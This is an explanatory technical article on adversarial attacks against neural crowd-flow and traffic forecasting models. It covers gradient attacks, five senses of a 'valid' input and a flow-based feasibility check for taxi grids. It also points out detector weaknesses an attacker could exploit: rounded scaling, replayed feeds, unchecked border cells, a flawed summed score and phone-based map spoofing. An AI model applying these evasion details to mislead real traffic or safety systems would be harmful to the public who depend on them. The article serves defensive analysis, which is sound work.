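# Validity constraints on adversarial attacks against crowd and traffic forecasting

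## Crowd and traffic forecasting, and what an adversarial attack does to it

Crowd and traffic forecasting uses recent measurements to predict how many people or vehicles will enter and leave each part of a city, or how fast traffic will move on its roads. Navigation services, signal control and congestion management rely on it. It also has a use in public safety. In *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction*, Zhang, Zheng and Qi (2016) begin with the crush that killed 36 people at Shanghai's 2015 New Year's Eve celebrations, and argue that a city that can forecast crowds can send out warnings, control traffic or evacuate people in advance.

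Neural networks make the most accurate of these forecasts, but, as in their other uses, small and carefully chosen changes to the input can push the output far off. Making such changes on purpose is called an adversarial attack. Forecasting data describes a physical process, so the altered numbers may describe something that cannot happen, such as taxis arriving in a district when none has left the districts around it. An input is valid if it could have come from a real state of the world. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to study attacks on crowd-flow models. Their paper, *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, found that the standard attacks produce inputs that break simple rules like the one in the taxi example.

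### City grids and sensor networks

The usual crowd dataset, TaxiBJ, comes from the GPS traces of more than 34,000 Beijing taxis. Zhang and colleagues divided the city into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and counted movements in and out of each cell during every half-hour. A cell's inflow is the number of times a taxi went from outside the cell to inside it between one recorded position and the next, and its outflow is the number of times a taxi went from inside to outside. Each half-hour gives one frame, which consists of a table of inflows and a table of outflows, 2,048 numbers in all. The dataset has 22,459 frames.

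A frame holds only the total inflow and outflow for each cell, so it can record that 200 taxis entered a cell but not where they came from. The traces behind the frame could also give the number of people who travel from each place to each other place, which *Generic and Dynamic Graph Representation Learning for Crowd Flow Modeling* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls origin–destination flow.

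Models train better on small numbers, so researchers rescale the counts first. Ali and colleagues divide each count by 1,000 and cap the result at 1, so 200 taxis become 0.2, while 1,000 and 1,400 taxis both become 1. Zhang and colleagues had earlier rescaled the same data to the range from −1 to 1. Attack sizes are quoted in rescaled units, so 0.02 represents a different number of taxis on each scale.

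Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, prepared two road-sensor benchmarks that researchers still use: METR-LA, with 207 loop detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, and PEMS-BAY, with 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each sensor gives one speed reading every five minutes. The sensors do not sit on a grid, so Li and colleagues join them in a graph, a set of points with weighted links. The link between two sensors at road distance d has weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is the spread of the distances, and the weight is zero beyond a cut-off distance. They use road distance because two sensors on opposite sides of a highway can be close together and record very different speeds. Unlike a count, the speed at one sensor can rise without anything leaving another.

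### From past frames to a forecast

A forecaster reads a window of recent frames as a single input. In most experiments of Ali and colleagues the window holds the current frame and the five before it:

ŷ(t+1) = F( x(t−5), x(t−4), …, x(t) )

Here x(t) is the frame at time t, F is the model and ŷ(t+1) is its forecast of the next frame. At 9:00 the model takes the six half-hour frames since 6:00, 12,288 numbers in all, and forecasts the 2,048 numbers in the frame for 9:00 to 9:30. At 9:30 the input drops its oldest frame and adds the newest, so each frame appears in six successive inputs. On the sensor benchmarks, *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) uses twelve speed readings, covering an hour, to predict the next twelve.

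Three families of model are common. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes all the input numbers through successive layers of weighted sums, and its structure does not encode which cells are neighbours. A convolutional residual network slides small filters over the grid, mixing each cell's value with those of its neighbours. Shortcuts around its layers allow it to be deep enough to link distant parts of the city. A graph network mixes values along the links of a graph, which suits sensors on roads. Ali and colleagues attacked one model type from each family: an MLP, Zhang and colleagues' STResnet, and TGCN, a graph network that also tracks change over time. They cut STResnet down to half-hourly history so that all three would take the same input.

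The best version of Zhang and colleagues' residual network had a root-mean-square error of 16.69 taxis per cell per half-hour on TaxiBJ, compared with 57.69 for predicting the historical average for that time of the week. A good model therefore has an error of about 17 taxis even without an attack.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the input x. An attacker with a particular wrong forecast in mind, y_target, looks for

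the δ that minimises ( F(x + δ) − y_target )², subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every entry i

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most by which any single entry may change. The largest absolute entry of δ is called its ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity"), so the constraint is called an ℓ∞ limit or an ε-ball. It applies to each entry separately and does not cap the number of changes or their sum.

Two methods of solving the problem appear in nearly every study. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss, which tells for each input entry whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every entry by the full ε in the helpful direction:

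δ = −ε · sign( gradient of the loss )

Projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of size α. It recomputes the gradient after each one and cuts back ("projects") any entry that has gone past the limit:

δ_new = clip( δ_old − α · sign( gradient of the loss ), −ε, ε )

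An invented example with two cells illustrates both. In the last half-hour, 200 taxis entered cell A and 100 entered cell B, so in thousands of taxis, a = 0.200 and b = 0.100. Suppose the model forecasts A's next inflow as F = a − 0.5b + 0.05, because a busy B draws taxis away from A. Without an attack, the forecast is 0.200, or 200 taxis. The attacker wants a forecast of 300 and has a budget of ε = 0.020, which allows a change of up to 20 taxis in each input.

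The loss starts at (0.200 − 0.300)² = 0.0100. Its gradient is −0.2 for a and +0.1 for b, so raising a or lowering b reduces the loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises A by 20 taxis and lowers B by 20. PGD with steps of 8 taxis reaches the same result in three steps. The third step would bring each change to 24 taxis, but the projection cuts it back to 20.

| | Inflow A | Inflow B | Forecast for A | Loss |
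|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.0100 |
| FGSM | 220 | 80 | 230 | 0.0049 |
| PGD, step 1 | 208 | 92 | 212 | 0.0077 |
| PGD, step 2 | 216 | 84 | 224 | 0.0058 |
| PGD, step 3, after projection | 220 | 80 | 230 | 0.0049 |

The forecast moved by 30 taxis although no entry moved by more than 20. For a linear model, the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.020 × (1 + 0.5). With n entries and an average absolute weight of m, the output can move by ε·m·n, so tiny changes to thousands of entries can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples this way, arguing that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

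The two methods tie here because the model is linear and the target is out of reach. Suppose the attacker wants 212 taxis instead. FGSM still moves both entries by the full 20, so the forecast lands on 230, which is 18 from the target. With no attack, it would have been only 12 away. PGD reaches 212 after one step and stops because the gradient there is zero. Real models are also nonlinear, which makes a single large step even riskier. Ali and colleagues saw this effect on their five-layer MLP, where FGSM became slightly less effective as its budget grew, which they attributed to gradients that hold only near the starting point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than optimal.

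How close PGD comes to the best possible attack is an empirical question. On two image datasets, Mądry and colleagues ran it from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, so the result may not hold for forecasters.

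### Goals, access and how to read the loss

The attack above is targeted, which means it pulls the forecast towards a value the attacker chose. An untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from the truth in whatever direction is easiest. The untargeted FGSM of Goodfellow and colleagues adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the input, to raise the loss against the true answer. The targeted version that Ali and colleagues use subtracts this term instead, to lower the loss against the chosen answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as one step of gradient descent.

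An untargeted attack is difficult in forecasting because the attacker does not know the true future value. Liu and colleagues instead use the model's unattacked forecast, with a little random noise added, in place of the true value and push the attacked forecast away from it.

A higher loss means a stronger attack when the attack is untargeted, but a lower loss means a stronger attack when it is targeted, as in the table, because the loss is then the distance to the attacker's goal. Ali and colleagues report targeted attacks throughout and treat the model with the smaller adversarial loss as more vulnerable. However, their definition of the metric says that a smaller value indicates a more robust model. This contradicts both their formula and the rest of the paper, and following it would reverse every comparison between models.

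Averages can mislead too. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, points out that a realistic attacker wants to distort one corridor, perhaps to divert drivers from it, and that an error averaged over the whole network hides such an attack. If forecasts at 5 of PEMS-BAY's 325 sensors go wrong by an extra 20 miles per hour, the network average rises by about 0.3. He therefore reports the error at the sensors under attack next to the network-wide figure. (His "target" is a set of places, whereas the target of Ali and colleagues is a complete forecast for the city.)

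Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or train a substitute model and compute an attack on it, which may not work on the original. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the model and the inputs but not the true future values. In their tests on PEMS-BAY, with a tenth of the sensors under attack, the mean absolute error of the forecasts rose from 2.03 to 6.47 in the white-box case, from 1.98 to 6.13 in the grey-box case and from 1.98 to 4.56 in the black-box case. The black-box attack was weaker, but it still more than doubled the error. Ali and colleagues assume white-box access in all their experiments, and Zhang regards such results as an upper bound on what a real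 attacker could do.

### What a small ε means for a table of counts

The limit ε came from work on images, where it had a clear meaning. In the best-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, ε was 0.007, the smallest change an 8-bit picture can store, and no viewer would notice it. Mądry and colleagues state that for images they choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, meaning that two pictures within ε of each other look the same to a person.

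A table of taxi counts has no such viewer. To match the precision of the data, ε would have to be below 0.001, which is less than one taxi. The attacker could then change nothing, because the counts are whole numbers. Ali and colleagues use budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, which are 10 to 100 taxis in every entry. Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.5 on speeds scaled from 0 to 1, which is half the full range, and still say the constraint keeps the change imperceptible to humans. Zhang calls the ε-ball "the wrong constraint for sensors". Whoever controls a sensor can make it report any value the hardware allows, and has no reason to stay close to the real reading.

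A small ε also doesn't guarantee that an input is physically possible. A change of 20 taxis is only slightly larger than the ordinary error of a good forecast. But suppose that in the example above, the cells from which a taxi could have reached A recorded 210 departures in that half-hour. The true count of 200 arrivals is consistent with that total, but the attacked count of 220 exceeds it by ten, and a rule that compares each cell's inflow with its neighbours' outflow would detect the excess. An attacker who adds 20 to every inflow entry and leaves the outflows unchanged stays within the budget, yet adds 20,480 arrivals across the grid in one half-hour with no extra departures. A standard attack can also be inconsistent over time. It computes a new δ for every forecast, so a frame that appears in six successive inputs can have six different values for the same past half-hour.

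Genuine readings can change by large amounts. A crash can slow a highway from full speed to a crawl within a few readings, a change far larger than any ε an image researcher would accept.

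## Five meanings of a valid input

Authors use "valid" to mean different things. Ali and colleagues call an input valid if each cell's arrivals and departures are compatible with those of the surrounding cells. Zhang calls a false reading that resembles a traffic jam a "valid input state" because a working sensor could report it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a study of malware that evades detection, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) count a change as valid only if it passes several tests, including whether the result looks genuine to a human analyst.

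"Realizable" is also ambiguous. Ali and colleagues use it for an attack that someone could carry out by adding devices to the streets. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) study false readings from Melbourne's pedestrian counters, and use "physical realisability" to mean only that a count is a whole number no higher than the device can register.

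These uses mix up five requirements. Each defines a set of allowed inputs, and an input can be in some of these sets but not others.

### The five requirements

The simplest is that the values are well formed, meaning that the recording device could have produced each number. For counts, the allowed set is

{ x : every xᵢ is a whole number and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ mᵢ }

where mᵢ is the highest count that device i can register. Anyone can check this one entry at a time. Attacks on rescaled numbers break it easily: where 1 stands for 1,000 taxis, a change of 0.0005 is half a taxi, and taking 0.02 from an entry of 0.01 leaves minus ten taxis.

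Next come relations between entries at one moment:

{ x : gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every rule j }

Here gⱼ(x) is the amount by which x breaks rule j. On a crowd grid, it could be a cell's inflow minus the total outflow of nearby cells, which gives one half of the neighbour-flow condition. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) applies such rules to loan records, where the amount, interest rate and term together determine the monthly instalment. An attacker who changes only the instalment makes the record inconsistent, even though each value is plausible on its own.

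Agreement across time, or window consistency, can only be checked over a sequence of inputs. A sequence is valid if each observation has the same value in every input where it appears. A limit on how sharply speeds may change within a few minutes also concerns time, but genuine traffic can exceed it, so it belongs under plausibility.

Realizability depends on who is attacking and on what really happened:

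A(x) = { x′ : some action open to this attacker turns the true record x into x′ }

Ali and colleagues distinguish a digital attacker, who has broken into the data pipeline and can write numbers directly, from a physical attacker, who can only add devices to the city and so cannot make any entry of x′ lower than the same entry of x. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes constrained domains from constrained adversaries in network traffic. The domain prevents any attacker from passing off a packet that violates the internet protocol as normal traffic, while a particular attacker may also be unable to control a packet's round-trip time. The loan data of Simonetto and colleagues has 94 limits on single features, 10 relations between features and 19 features that the attacker cannot change, so it involves three of the five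 requirements.

Plausibility means that the input passes a stated test:

{ x : s(x) ≤ η }

The score s(x) measures how odd the input looks, and η is the alarm threshold. In the malware work of Pierazzi and colleagues, the tests are typically manual, and each returns a pass or a fail. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues compute a score from the gap between the reported and predicted counts and from how far the estimated flows are from balancing at street junctions. They set the threshold so that about 1% of attack-free hours raise an alarm. An attack that stays below this threshold is stealthy against their detector, but another detector may easily catch it.

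An input that working devices could have recorded from a real state of the world necessarily meets the first three requirements. It may not meet the other two, because attackers may be unable to produce it and an observer may find it strange.

### Hard rules and learned regularities

Some rules follow from what the data mean. One is that people do not appear or vanish at a street corner. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues point out that this holds even on streets without a counter, and regardless of the parameters a model has learned. The rule is harder to apply in practice because people enter and leave the street through shops, stations and car parks, and nobody counts them all. The model therefore has to learn how large an imbalance to allow at each junction.

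The neighbour-flow condition also has exceptions in practice. Ali and colleagues report that up to 0.5% of genuine inputs fail it. They compare each cell with those up to two cells away, so a taxi that moves more than two cells between recorded positions could break the condition, because its departure would not be counted.

Other rules are learned from examples. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) use Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that some recorded example breaks. Suppose a city records two facts about every half-hour: whether more than 5,000 people left the stadium's cell, and whether it was after ten at night. The algorithm starts with four rules, each forbidding one of the four possible combinations. It deletes three of them because the data include quiet afternoons, quiet nights and Saturday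 afternoon matches. The remaining rule is that a large crowd never leaves the stadium after ten. This rule fits all the data, but the first evening match that goes to extra time will break it.

The method needs no examples of forbidden inputs, which most datasets lack. It does need error-free records that represent the domain well, since a single wrong record is enough to delete a true rule. Sheatsley and colleagues also describe a trade-off. The strictest rules amount to memorising the training data and reject anything new, while looser rules accept unseen genuine inputs but may let in impossible ones. For their tests they chose the loosest rules the method could learn, because these leave the attacker the most room. They had already noted in the 2020 paper that learned rules can exclude combinations that are allowable but never occur in the dataset.

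The pandemic broke a learned regularity on a large scale without producing anything impossible. From March 2020, Melbourne's pedestrian counts fell by an order of magnitude. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replayed that period with no attack in it, a detector with a fixed threshold flagged 83% of the hours in the first month. Their own detector, which keeps adjusting its threshold, flagged 42% of the hours in that month and 6% over the whole nineteen months. They concede that in the first days nobody could have distinguished the drop from a coordinated attack that scaled the counts down.

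### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the problem space, which contains objects in the world, from the feature space, which contains the numbers a model takes as input. A feature mapping φ converts the objects into those numbers. For taxi data, an object z is the movement of all the taxis, φ converts that movement into frames by counting, and the model's input is x = φ(z). An input is then valid if some possible z produces it. Simonetto and colleagues likewise note that an input computed from a real object satisfies every constraint by construction.

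A feature-space attack adds a perturbation δ to the input x, so the model receives x + δ. In a problem-space attack, the attacker applies an action T to the object z, and the model receives φ(T(z)), the features of the changed object. Most attacks in the literature are computed in feature space, where gradients are available. The attacker must then find an action that produces the perturbed features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem. There may be no such action, as with the earlier attack that left more arrivals than departures, or there may be many, because different taxi movements can give the same totals.

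Actions in the world also change more numbers than the attacker wants to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, η, so that

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

An attacker who drives 20 extra taxis into cell A raises A's inflow by 20 and also raises the outflow of the cells the taxis came from. In the earlier two-cell example, an attacker who can only add taxis could not lower B, so the forecast would reach only 220 instead of 230.

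They prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same limits. They also prove that if a feature-space attack exists, a problem-space attack does too, provided that for every allowed δ the attacker has an action that produces exactly that δ and meets all the problem-space constraints. Their proofs concern classifiers, but the first result should carry over to forecasters, because a change in the world can affect the forecast only through the input. The requirement about actions holds for digital images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately. It nearly holds for someone who can rewrite a traffic feed, and fails for someone on the street with a limited number of phones.

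An attacker can also act on the measuring device. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) names crowdsourced data and physical traffic sensors as two targets for attackers who want to mislead navigation. Tampering with a sensor changes φ but not the traffic. Such an attack is realizable even if the readings describe traffic that could not exist.

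### Four hard cases

The table applies the five requirements to four cases. In the two middle rows, the attacker alters the whole network.

| | Well-formed values | Relations at one moment | Agreement across time | Realizable | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium emptying | Yes, unless a counter reaches its maximum | Yes | Yes | No attacker | Not to a test that knows only ordinary evenings |
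| Yesterday's record replayed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attacker replaces each frame before anyone stores it | With write access to the feed | Usually |
| Every count multiplied by 0.9 | Only after rounding | Yes, before rounding | Yes, on the same condition | With write access to the feed | Usually |
| Real phones sent to one street | Yes | Yes | Yes | With enough phones | Yes, if the test uses only phone data |

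When a match ends, thousands of people leave one cell and arrive in the cells around it. The counts balance, and an alarm would be a mistake. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues warn against confusing "an unusual reading" with "an attacked reading", and they give their model data on the weather, public holidays and scheduled large events so that it can predict some of the unusual readings. One detector can therefore classify a frame as implausible while another, which takes the fixture list as input, classifies the same frame as plausible.

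A replay has the opposite problem, because yesterday's counts obey every physical rule but are false today. Whether they also pass a check for window consistency depends on when the attacker swaps them in. If the attacker swaps each frame as it arrives, every later input contains the same false value and nothing conflicts. If the attacker swaps all six frames of the nine o'clock input at once, the operator can see that they conflict with the half-hours already stored.

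Replays of part of a network are easier to catch because the unaffected sensors nearby still report today's traffic. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replayed old counts at 5 of 58 counters. Their detector took a median of 15 hours to raise an alarm and missed 3% of the attacks for a whole week. CUSUM, an older statistical method that adds up small deviations, took 43 hours and missed 15%. If every counter replayed the same day, there would be no current counts to compare against, and the operator would need other evidence, such as a camera or a change in the weather.

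Multiplying every count by 0.9 leaves linear relations intact, because both sides of each inequality shrink by the same factor. Ali and colleagues suggest that this property explains why attacks on their simplest network passed the neighbour-flow check more often than attacks on the other two. A rule containing a fixed number, such as the number of tickets sold, does not scale this way. Multiplying can also turn whole counts into fractions, as when 205 taxis become 184.5.

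Rounding removes the fractions but can leave a cell with more arrivals than its neighbours have departures. Suppose that 18 taxis enter a cell and that only three nearby cells record departures, 6 each. Scaling by 0.9 reduces both totals to 16.2. After rounding, the cell has 16 arrivals but each neighbour has 5 departures, 15 in all, so one arrival has no matching departure. This matters only where the totals are nearly equal. In a busy district, the total outflow of the surrounding cells usually far exceeds the inflow of the central cell. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues included rounded scaling among their attacks. When five counters were cut to 0.8 of their true values, their detector needed a median of 13 hours to detect the attack. They did not test a cut as mild as 0.9.

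The phones are the most awkward case, because no number is false. Weckert (2020), in *Google Maps Hacks*, describes pulling 99 second-hand smartphones along a street in a handcart, which turned the street from green to red on the map. According to the broadcaster NDTV, Google interprets many slow-moving phones as a traffic jam. NDTV also cautions that Weckert gave few further details and could have faked the result. If his account is accurate, the phones were on the street, moved at the speed they reported and passed from one place to the next like any others. The mistake is to treat 99 phones as 99 travellers. Ali and colleagues make the same assumption when they count devices and take the totals as roughly equal to numbers of people. No rule about phone counts could have revealed that the street was empty, though a roadside camera would have.

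Calling an input "valid" is therefore incomplete without specifying which rule it meets, who checks it and with what data. Ali and colleagues assign the check to the forecaster's operator, who keeps earlier inputs in memory. An operator who discards them can still compare neighbouring cells but cannot tell whether past values have been changed. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues' detector relies on a period of archived data in which they assume no counter was under attack, though they admit nobody can verify this. An attacker who can alter that data can influence the threshold used to check the attacker's later readings.

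## Spatial validity: every arrival needs a departure

The neighbour-flow condition of Ali and colleagues rests on the fact that a taxi entering one cell of the grid must have left another. To derive it, let m(u, v) be the number of movements from cell u to cell v in one half-hour. The two counts for a cell are then sums of movements:

in(v) = Σ m(u, v), added over all cells u

out(u) = Σ m(u, v), added over all cells v

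Suppose that no taxi moves more than two cells in any direction between one recorded position and the next. Every arrival in v then came from one of the other 24 cells in the 5 by 5 block centred on v. Call this set of cells N(v). None of them can have sent more taxis to v than it sent out altogether, so m(u, v) ≤ out(u), and adding over the block gives

in(v) ≤ Σ out(u), added over the cells u in N(v)

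The same argument with arrivals and departures exchanged gives

out(v) ≤ Σ in(u), added over the cells u in N(v)

These two inequalities make up the neighbour-flow condition. Neither compares a cell's inflow with its own outflow, so a cell containing a stadium can take in thousands of people before a match and send out almost nobody.

The rule is loose because its derivation treats every departure from the 24 cells as available to v, although most of those taxis went somewhere else. In a district where every cell has 100 arrivals and 100 departures, an attacker could raise one cell's inflow to 2,400 before breaking the rule. The attack described earlier, which adds 20 to every inflow and leaves the outflows unchanged, would pass everywhere in that district. It would fail only in quiet areas, where a cell might suddenly have 20 arrivals with no departures around it. Using a block of 3 by 3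 cells would lower the limit from 2,400 to 800, but it would also reject genuine trips by taxis that skip a cell between recorded positions.

### The check as a convolution

A convolution slides a small table of weights, called a filter, over the grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Ali and colleagues use two 5 by 5 filters. One has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so applying it to the inflow table returns each cell's own inflow. The other has a 0 in the centre and ones elsewhere, so applying it to the outflow table returns the total outflow of the 24 surrounding cells. Subtracting the second result from the first gives an inflow score for every cell:

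s_in(v) = in(v) − Σ out(u), added over the cells u in N(v)

A positive score means that the cell has more arrivals than its surroundings can explain. Exchanging the two tables gives the outflow score, s_out(v).

Take cell A from the earlier example, with a true inflow of 200 and an attacked inflow of 220. Suppose that the outflows in the block around it are as follows, with A in the middle:

| | Two west | One west | Same column | One east | Two east |
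|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two north | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| One north | 6 | 14 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Same row | 9 | 18 | 150 (A) | 16 | 7 |
| One south | 4 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Two south | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The filter excludes A's own 150 departures and sums the other 24 entries to get 210. Without an attack, A's inflow score is 200 − 210 = −10, so the cell passes. The attack raises the score to 220 − 210 = +10, so the cell fails.

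The check uses nothing from the forecasting model, so an operator can put it in front of an existing model without retraining. Its result depends on how the operator has rescaled the counts. Dividing them all by 1,000 changes nothing, but on the scale from −1 to 1 that Zhang and colleagues used, a count of zero becomes −1. In an empty city, the check would then compare −1 with −24, the sum of 24 such values, and report a violation in every cell with a full block around it. An operator using that scale has to convert the values back to counts first.

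### Slack in one score can hide a violation in the other

The condition has two halves, and an input should fail if it breaks either one. The 2023 preprint of Ali and colleagues instead adds the two scores and only then tests the sign:

score(v) = relu( s_in(v) + s_out(v) )

The function relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The detector flags an input whose score is above zero. The formula produces one score per cell, so a single positive score is presumably enough to flag the input.

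Suppose the cells around A received 240 taxis in the half-hour of the attack. A sent out 150, so its outflow score is 150 − 240 = −90. The sum of the two scores is 10 − 90 = −80. Relu turns this into zero, so the formula accepts an input that breaks the rule.

Writing out the sum reveals how much weaker the test has become. The score is positive only if

in(v) + out(v) > Σ ( in(u) + out(u) ), added over the cells u in N(v)

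In other words, one cell must have more traffic than all 24 of its neighbours combined. Any input that the formula flags breaks the neighbour-flow condition, since the sum of two numbers can be positive only if at least one of them is. But the formula misses many inputs that break the condition. Applying relu to each score before adding fixes this, and gives A a score of 10 + 0 = 10.

If the preprint's experiments used the printed formula, the full rule would reject at least as many genuine inputs as Ali and colleagues report and let through no more attacked ones. If their code tested the two halves separately, only the equation is wrong. Their main result, that the detector caught every standard attack, holds in both cases because the window-consistency check caught all of those attacks by itself. The 2024 journal version shortens the attack's name to CVP and repeats the main result in its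 abstract. Anyone implementing the detector should compare the equations in the two versions or test each half separately.

### Seven cells that pass every check

Even with both halves tested properly, the neighbour-flow condition accepts some impossible frames. The table gives an example in which a street is divided into seven cells in a row and a taxi can move only to an adjacent cell. It lists each cell's counts next to the condition's limits.

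| Cell | Inflow | Neighbours' outflow | Outflow | Neighbours' inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No movement of taxis could produce these counts, even though no cell's inflow exceeds its neighbours' outflow, no cell's outflow exceeds its neighbours' inflow, and arrivals and departures both total 12. Cell 1's only neighbour is cell 2, so its four arrivals must have come from there. Cell 3 also received four taxis, which must have come from cell 2 because cell 4 sent none. Cell 2 would therefore have had to send out eight taxis, but it sent four.

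The rule misses this because it checks cells 1 and 3 separately and counts the same four departures for both. At the other end of the street, cells 5 and 7 sent out a total of eight taxis. These could only have gone to cells 4 and 6, which received a total of four.

Larger grids have the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without designing a frame this carefully. In the district with 100 arrivals and 100 departures per cell, when an attacker raises several neighbouring inflows at once, the check counts the same surrounding departures several times because it tests each cell separately.

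### The exact test: a table of movements

A frame is possible if some set of movements could have produced it. These movements can be written as a table m(u, v), whose rows are the cells that taxis left and whose columns are the cells they entered. No entry can be negative, and entries must be zero for pairs of cells out of reach of each other. Each row must add up to the outflow of its cell, and each column must add up to the inflow of its cell. Any table that meets these conditions is enough, even if it differs from the true one.

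Long before neural networks were used to forecast crowds, mathematicians had worked out when such tables exist. Gale (1957), in *A Theorem on Flows in Networks*, considered networks with links of limited capacity, where some points supply goods and others demand them. He proved that the supplies can meet the demands if and only if no group of points has a net demand greater than the capacity of the links leading into it. The condition is necessary because a group cannot receive more than its links can carry. More surprisingly, it is also sufficient. Fulkerson, in *A Network-Flow Feasibility Theorem and Combinatorial Applications*, calls this the supply-demand theorem and applies results of this kind to tables with limits on their row sums, column sums and entries.

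Neither mathematician wrote about crowd grids, and the check of Ali and colleagues does not use the theorem, so the application that follows comes from none of these papers. Represent each cell by two points, one that supplies its outflow and one that demands its inflow. Link a supply point to a demand point, with unlimited capacity, whenever a taxi could move from the first cell to the second. Now choose any group S of receiving cells and let N(S) be all the cells from which a taxi could reach at least one member of S. The demand points of S and the supply points of N(S) form a group that no link enters from outside. Gale's condition therefore becomes

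Σ in(v), added over S ≤ Σ out(u), added over N(S), for every group S

If total inflow equals total outflow, this condition holds exactly when a movement table exists. Gale also showed that whole-number supplies and demands always allow a whole-number solution, so every entry in the table can be a whole number of taxis.

Groups with one member give the first half of the neighbour-flow condition. The second half comes from taking S to be all the cells that taxis from u cannot reach. Arrivals in S must come from cells other than u, so they number at most the total outflow minus out(u). Total inflow equals total outflow, so the remaining arrivals, which are in N(u), must number at least out(u). The published rule therefore checks two of the many groups for each cell. In the seven-cell street, the violation appears for the group S = {1, 3}, which has an inflow of 8, while N(S) consists of cells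 2 and 4, which have a combined outflow of 4.

Testing larger groups of cells gives a much tighter limit. In the uniform district, a block of 10 by 10 cells can receive arrivals only from the 14 by 14 block around it, which has 196 cells and 19,600 departures. The average inflow per cell in the smaller block therefore cannot exceed 196, whereas the neighbour-flow condition allows 2,400 for a cell checked in isolation. Across the whole city, total inflow cannot exceed total outflow, so the attack that adds 20 to every inflow fails.

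A grid of 1,024 cells has 2 to the power of 1,024 possible groups, a number with 309 digits, which is too many to check one by one. A maximum-flow algorithm avoids this. It assigns some movements, then repeatedly searches for a chain of links along which it can fit in more, rerouting earlier movements if necessary, and stops when no such chain exists. For TaxiBJ with a reach of two cells, the network has 2,048 points and 22,692 links, which is small for such an algorithm. The frame passes if the flow accounts for every arrival and the totals agree. If some arrivals are left unaccounted for, the algorithm's last, unsuccessful search identifies a group that breaks the condition. Gale's proof relies on this fact, which Ford and Fulkerson had established as the minimum cut theorem.

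On the seven-cell street, the algorithm might first send the four taxis from cell 2 to cell 1. To serve cell 3, it would have to take them away from cell 1, which would not increase the total flow. Cell 6 can get its four taxis from either side. The maximum flow is 8 out of 12, so four arrivals have no matching departure.

The test is exact for a single frame, but it does not track how many taxis each cell holds. Suppose a cell has 200 more reported departures than arrivals in every half-hour of a day. Each frame can pass, but over the day's 48 frames the cell would lose 9,600 taxis, more than a quarter of the fleet that supplied TaxiBJ's data. An operator could catch this with a running total, provided few taxis switch their trackers on or off inside the cell.

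### Where genuine data break the rule

The derivation assumed that every movement starts and ends on the grid, covers at most two cells, and adds a departure and an arrival to the same frame. Real records do not always satisfy these assumptions.

At the city's edge, taxis also arrive from outside the grid. If 30 taxis enter a quiet border cell from a motorway and the cells around it record 10 departures, the frame breaks the rule although nothing is wrong. The block around such a cell is also incomplete. A corner cell has 8 neighbours within two cells and an ordinary edge cell has 14, compared with 24 in the interior. The formulas of Ali and colleagues do not cover this case. Treating the missing cells as zeros risks false alarms, while skipping every cell with an incomplete block leaves 240 of the 1,024 cells unchecked, a strip two cells wide around the city that an attacker could use. With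 the movement table, a cleaner solution is to add an "outside" cell with unlimited arrivals and departures and link it to that strip. Total arrivals and departures on the grid then no longer have to match, but any difference must come from traffic across the border.

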